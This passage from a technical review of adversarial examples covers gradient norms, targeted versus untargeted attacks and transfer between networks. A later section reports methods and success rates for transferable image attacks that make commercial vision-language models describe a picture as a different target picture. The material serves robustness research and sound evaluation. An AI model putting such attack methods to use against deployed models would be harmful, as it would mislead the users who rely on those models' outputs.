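In one experiment, convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10, some with a penalty on the gradient and others on adversarial examples from one-step or repeated attacks. An attack could change each pixel by 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 brightness steps. The average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. Networks with the same clean accuracy were also about equally vulnerable. This is strong evidence that steep gradients cause much of the vulnerability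 to very small attacks, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget is about six times as large, and curvature can matter more at that size.

They then enlarged the images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels across by copying pixels. As their theory for random weights predicts, the L1 norm of the trained networks' loss gradient grew in proportion to the image's width, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training could slow this growth considerably with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy began to fall only when the growth had nearly stopped.

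Downsizing the images before classifying them would also have removed the copied pixels. But on originally high-resolution photographs, adversarial training gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness at full size than at reduced size. The extra pixels made the networks easier to attack only because the networks used them badly after ordinary training.

As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from its training data, a network may return to gradients like those it had at the start of training. If so, the theorems on random weights are relevant to trained networks too. The researchers also found that training past the lowest training loss improved test accuracy slightly but severely reduced robustness, so stopping early is a partial defence.

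### Why a more linear network can be more robust

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin and colleagues made image networks more robust by training them to be more nearly linear around the training inputs. If near-linearity made networks fragile, this training should have made them less robust.

The apparent contradiction disappears when we separate the two ways in which the loss can rise. Within a budget of ε,

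largest loss ≤ loss at x + ε · (dual norm of the gradient) + largest departure from linearity

A network can be fragile because its gradient is steep, because its loss curves sharply upward, or both. The random networks have very little curvature, but their gradient is steep relative to the size of their scores, so reducing curvature would not make them more robust.

Curvature harms adversarial training in a different way, by preventing the attack from finding the worst inputs. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, the one-step attack overshoots a peak in the loss, so training never lowers that peak. If the loss were linear over the whole perturbation budget, the same attack would find the worst input, and training could reduce the slope.

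The network with thresholds is much more robust than a typical random network. Along the shortest route to the boundary, its score is exactly linear and falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 50. A typical random network is almost as linear, but its score falls about 35 times as fast, so it reaches its boundary after a distance of about 1.

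## Are targeted attacks on deep networks harder than untargeted ones?

A targeted attack can never need a smaller change than an untargeted one, and in the three-class linear example the change had to be more than three times as large. For deep networks, the gap depends most on whether the attacker knows the network, and also on which class the attacker wants.

### Easy and hard targets

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner measured targeted attacks in three ways. The best case targets the wrong class that takes the smallest change to reach, so it is equivalent to an untargeted attack. The average case targets a random wrong class, and the worst case targets the class that takes the largest change to reach. They attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets on networks without defences, and their attacks succeeded every time.

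| Images | Measure of change | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 norm | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 norm | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | L2 norm | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST | Pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

In the L2 norm, a random target needed 1.3 times the untargeted change on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. The hardest target needed 1.9, 3 and 6.9 times the untargeted change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) found lower ratios than the ImageNet ones for photographs and generated pictures, at most about 2.6 for the hardest target. The gap is widest when the attacker has to change as few pixels as possible, though even 5,200 pixels are less than 6% of an ImageNet picture at the size used here.

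Part of the gap on ImageNet comes from having more classes. Suppose the distances to the wrong classes are spread evenly between 1 and 3. With nine wrong classes, the nearest is at about 1.2 and the farthest at about 2.8, so the worst case is 2.3 times the best. With 999 wrong classes, these distances are almost exactly 1 and 3, so the ratio rises to about 3 although no individual target has become harder. Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases using only 100 randomly chosen targets per ImageNet image, so the full gap may be larger than they reported.

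They also write that they can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness step. Their averages don't support this for every image and target, since the L-infinity change averaged 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the hardest, or about 1.5 and 2.5 steps. Either change would still be very hard to see.

### One step is rarely enough

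The targeted version of the fast gradient sign method takes one step that lowers the loss for the target class. Carlini and Wagner tested it on ImageNet, using whatever step size worked. One step produced a wrong answer for every image, but it produced a randomly chosen target class for only 2% of them. Repeating smaller steps raised the success rate for random targets to 99%, and reached 98% for the hardest targets.

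A straight line through a linear classifier's input space also misses the regions of most classes. Each class's score changes at a constant rate along the line, so a class can have the highest score on at most one stretch of it. If 1,000 classes had normally distributed starting scores and rates of change, only about six would have the highest score anywhere on the line. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result for deep networks. On a plane through one ImageNet photograph, defined by one network's gradient and a random direction, each of five networks predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels. An attack that recomputes the gradient can turn towards its target instead of staying on one line.

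The choice of loss also matters, as in the three-class linear example. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that attacks using cross-entropy made changes 25% to 29% larger than attacks using a loss based on Melis and colleagues' score difference, which is the target's score minus the highest other score.

Carlini and Wagner also checked how the target's score changes between an image and its adversarial version. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the score's correlation with distance from the image was above 0.9, which they took to mean that the score rises almost linearly. This is a lenient test, since even x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1.

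### The least likely class

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make a network misclassify one breed of sled dog as another. To produce more interesting mistakes, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, aimed each attack at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the original image. They changed the image in repeated small steps that raised this class's probability, keeping each pixel value within ε brightness levels of the original. They then printed the altered images and photographed them with a phone.

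The table gives the network's accuracy with ε = 16. The last column is the share of successful attacks that photography undid.

| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photographs | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untargeted step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated untargeted steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

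These figures count any wrong answer, so they don't measure how often the network chose the least likely class. They show that aiming at a difficult target can cause more errors than accepting any error. The targeted attack reduced accuracy on digital images to 1%. It also lost its effect most often when the images were photographed, and Kurakin and colleagues suggest that photography destroys the subtler patterns that repeated steps produce.

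The untargeted attack must have failed on many images that it could have caused the network to misclassify. It reduced accuracy to 12.7% with ε = 4 but only to 28.4% with ε = 16, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. Each test used a different set of 102 images, so chance may account for some of the difference.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a general reason for such results. Many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct class, while targeted ones raise its confidence in another, and the two searches can end at different inputs. Targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds mistakes that a single untargeted attack misses, as it did for the one-feature linear classifier.

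### When the attack has to transfer

The gap can be far wider if the attacker doesn't know the network and relies on transfer. Liu and colleagues tested this with five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they picked a target class far from the correct one in meaning. They computed attacks on one network, or on four at once, and tried them on another.

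| Attack computed on | Goal | Average change per pixel value, out of 255 | Success on another network | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Any wrong class | 23 | 61% to 95% | 80% |
| One network | Chosen class | 23 | 0% to 4% | 1.6% |
| Four networks | Any wrong class | 17 | 94% to 100% | 97% |
| Four networks | Chosen class | 31 | 11% to 46% | 32% |

The changes in the table are root-mean-square values, and they are more than ten times as large as the 1.7 brightness steps that Szegedy and colleagues used to fool AlexNet. Larger changes did not help the targeted attacks computed on a single network, so size alone does not explain the improvement with four networks.

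Liu and colleagues also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose networks and training data they didn't know, and judged the returned labels by eye. Of the images computed on one network, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For images computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Most of the images therefore missed their target but still worked as untargeted attacks.

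For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a dog so that network 1 classifies it as a ship, then try the altered photograph on network 2.

| | Dog score | Wolf score | Ship score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, original | 10 | 7 | 0 | Dog |
| Network 1, altered | 4 | 5 | 8 | Ship |
| Network 2, original | 10 | 7 | 0 | Dog |
| Network 2, altered | 5 | 6 | 2 | Wolf |

Largely the same changes make the image less like a dog across the networks, but the changes that make it more like a ship differ from network to network. An untargeted attack needs only changes that lower the dog score across networks, because any of the other 999 classes can then score highest. A targeted attack also needs those changes to raise the ship score across networks.

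Liu and colleagues' slice of the input space around one photograph fits this explanation. The boundaries around the correct class nearly coincided in the five networks, but farther from the photograph the networks gave different labels. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) draws the same conclusion from this work. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that classifiers often agreed on the wrong digit, but with only ten classes there were far fewer wrong labels to choose from.

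Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of their networks were almost perpendicular to one another. Attacks can still transfer because a small overlap is enough if the attack is long. A root-mean-square change below 2 brightness steps could fool a single network, and the untargeted attacks computed on one network, most of which transferred, were at least eleven times as long. With two linear classifiers that have equal margins, an attack eleven times as long as needed to fool one also fools the other if the cosine between their weight vectors is at least 0.09, an angle of 85 degrees or less. That cosine is still over 30 times the typical value for random directions in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

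The same geometry explains why attacking several networks at once helps. Suppose any two networks' directions towards the target have a cosine of 0.1. The average of four such directions has a cosine of 0.18 with the direction of a fifth, unknown network, because the parts specific to each network partly cancel. Adding more networks can raise this cosine to at most √0.1, or 0.32. To raise it further, the attacker needs networks that are more similar to the unknown one.

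Targeted attacks do seem to transfer better between similar models. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports that they transferred better between ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which both have connections that skip layers, than from either to VGG19, which has none. For untargeted attacks, however, Liu and colleagues had found that examples made for one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to other ResNets than to different designs.

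Targeted transfer rates reported in 2021 and 2022 vary widely with the method. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports a mean of 2% in its experiment. The 2022 paper on the distribution perspective reports 87.8% from ResNet-50 to VGG19, about 17 points higher than an earlier method that used repeated gradient steps. So for some pairs of image classifiers, most of the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks had closed by 2022.

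### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of targeted transfer use vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker chooses a second image as the target and tries to make the model describe the first image as if it were the second.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested this on 1,000 pairs of pictures. They computed each attack on five openly available models and limited the change to 16 brightness steps per pixel value. The commercial model then described the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the rating was at least 0.5. The table gives the success rates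 from August 2026 for their method and two earlier ones.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Jia and colleagues tuned their method on six older commercial models, where it averaged 75.0%. Its average of 66.7% on the five models in the table is a fairer measure because the method wasn't tuned on them.

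The rise since 2016 is mainly due to better attacks. On the six older commercial models, two earlier methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, while M-Attack (2025) succeeded 34.8% of the time. *DarkLLM* (2026) finds that the older AttackVLM method reaches its target in at most 3% of cases on five commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These low rates also show that the rating rarely counts two unrelated pictures as a match.

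Common image processing gave only partial protection against Jia and colleagues' attack. On 100 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time against the six older models with no defence. Six kinds of compression, filtering or purification reduced this rate to between 58.7% and 80.3%.

Attack success rates depend on the threshold for counting an attack as successful. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.9.

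| M-Attack on | Average similarity, two papers | Success at 0.5 | Success at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 and 0.27 | 21.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 and 0.40 | 42.5% | 3.1% |

The average similarities in the two papers are almost the same, so the threshold probably accounts for most of the difference in success. M-Attack often made a model mention the target's main subject, but rarely made it describe the whole target image.

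Even by the looser standard, targeted transfer has clearly improved. The nearest comparison from 2016 is the 18% success rate on Clarifai, where people also judged whether the answer was close to the target. Those images had a root-mean-square change of 31 brightness steps, while the limit in the 2026 tests keeps it to 16 or less.

Jia and colleagues' figures cover only targeted attacks, so it is harder to say how far the gap between targeted and untargeted success rates has narrowed. Since an untargeted attack can't succeed more than 100% of the time, the gap is at most 19 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 44 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was 78 points in Liu and colleagues' tests with a single network.

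Some recent attacks are designed to depend less on the particular models used to compute them. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) aims at several generated pictures of the target instead of one, and matches them in a model's intermediate layers as well as in its final output. The paper reports better targeted transfer to both open and commercial models than earlier methods achieved.

Another possible reason for the improvement is that models now represent a given subject more similarly. As Jia and colleagues note, many vision-language models process pictures with a separately trained encoder such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. If the encoders in different models learn similar directions for a subject, an attack aimed at that subject should transfer between the models. Only the companies that make the commercial models can check this for them.

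### What a robustness report should state

A defence can look far stronger than it is if its developers test it only with targeted attacks. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and an attacker can push any image into ten of the wrong classes within the perturbation budget. A targeted attack with one random target per image will succeed about 1% of the time, so the network will seem 99% robust, even though an untargeted attack could fool it on every image.

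Adversarial logit pairing is a defence that trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. Its developers claimed robustness on ImageNet only against targeted attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) tested that claim with random targets and a budget of 16/255, and the network's accuracy fell to 0.1%. The paper also includes a brief untargeted test but doesn't count it against the defence, since the developers had made no claim about such attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same restraint, and they ask developers to state the attacker's goal as part of the claim, test with both kinds of attack and say which kind produced each result.

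A report on targeted attacks should also separate the share of images that receive the chosen class from the share that receive any wrong class. If an attack aims for "ship" and the network outputs "wolf", the attack has missed its target but still caused an error. Of the Clarifai images computed on four networks, 76% received a wrong class, including the 18% that received the chosen one.

Whether an attack is targeted also affects how evaluators can check it. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so if one scores higher under an attack with this budget, the attack must be poor. This check works only for untargeted attacks, because the network gives the grey image a single label, which may not be the attacker's target.

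Papers that propose attacks can mislead in the opposite direction. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), many of them report only untargeted transfer, without analyzing which classes the networks predicted. A high success rate may then consist largely of confusions between similar dog breeds. Carlini and colleagues note that for a malware detector, the only error of interest may be classifying a malicious program as harmless, so an evaluation should report the success rate for that error alone.
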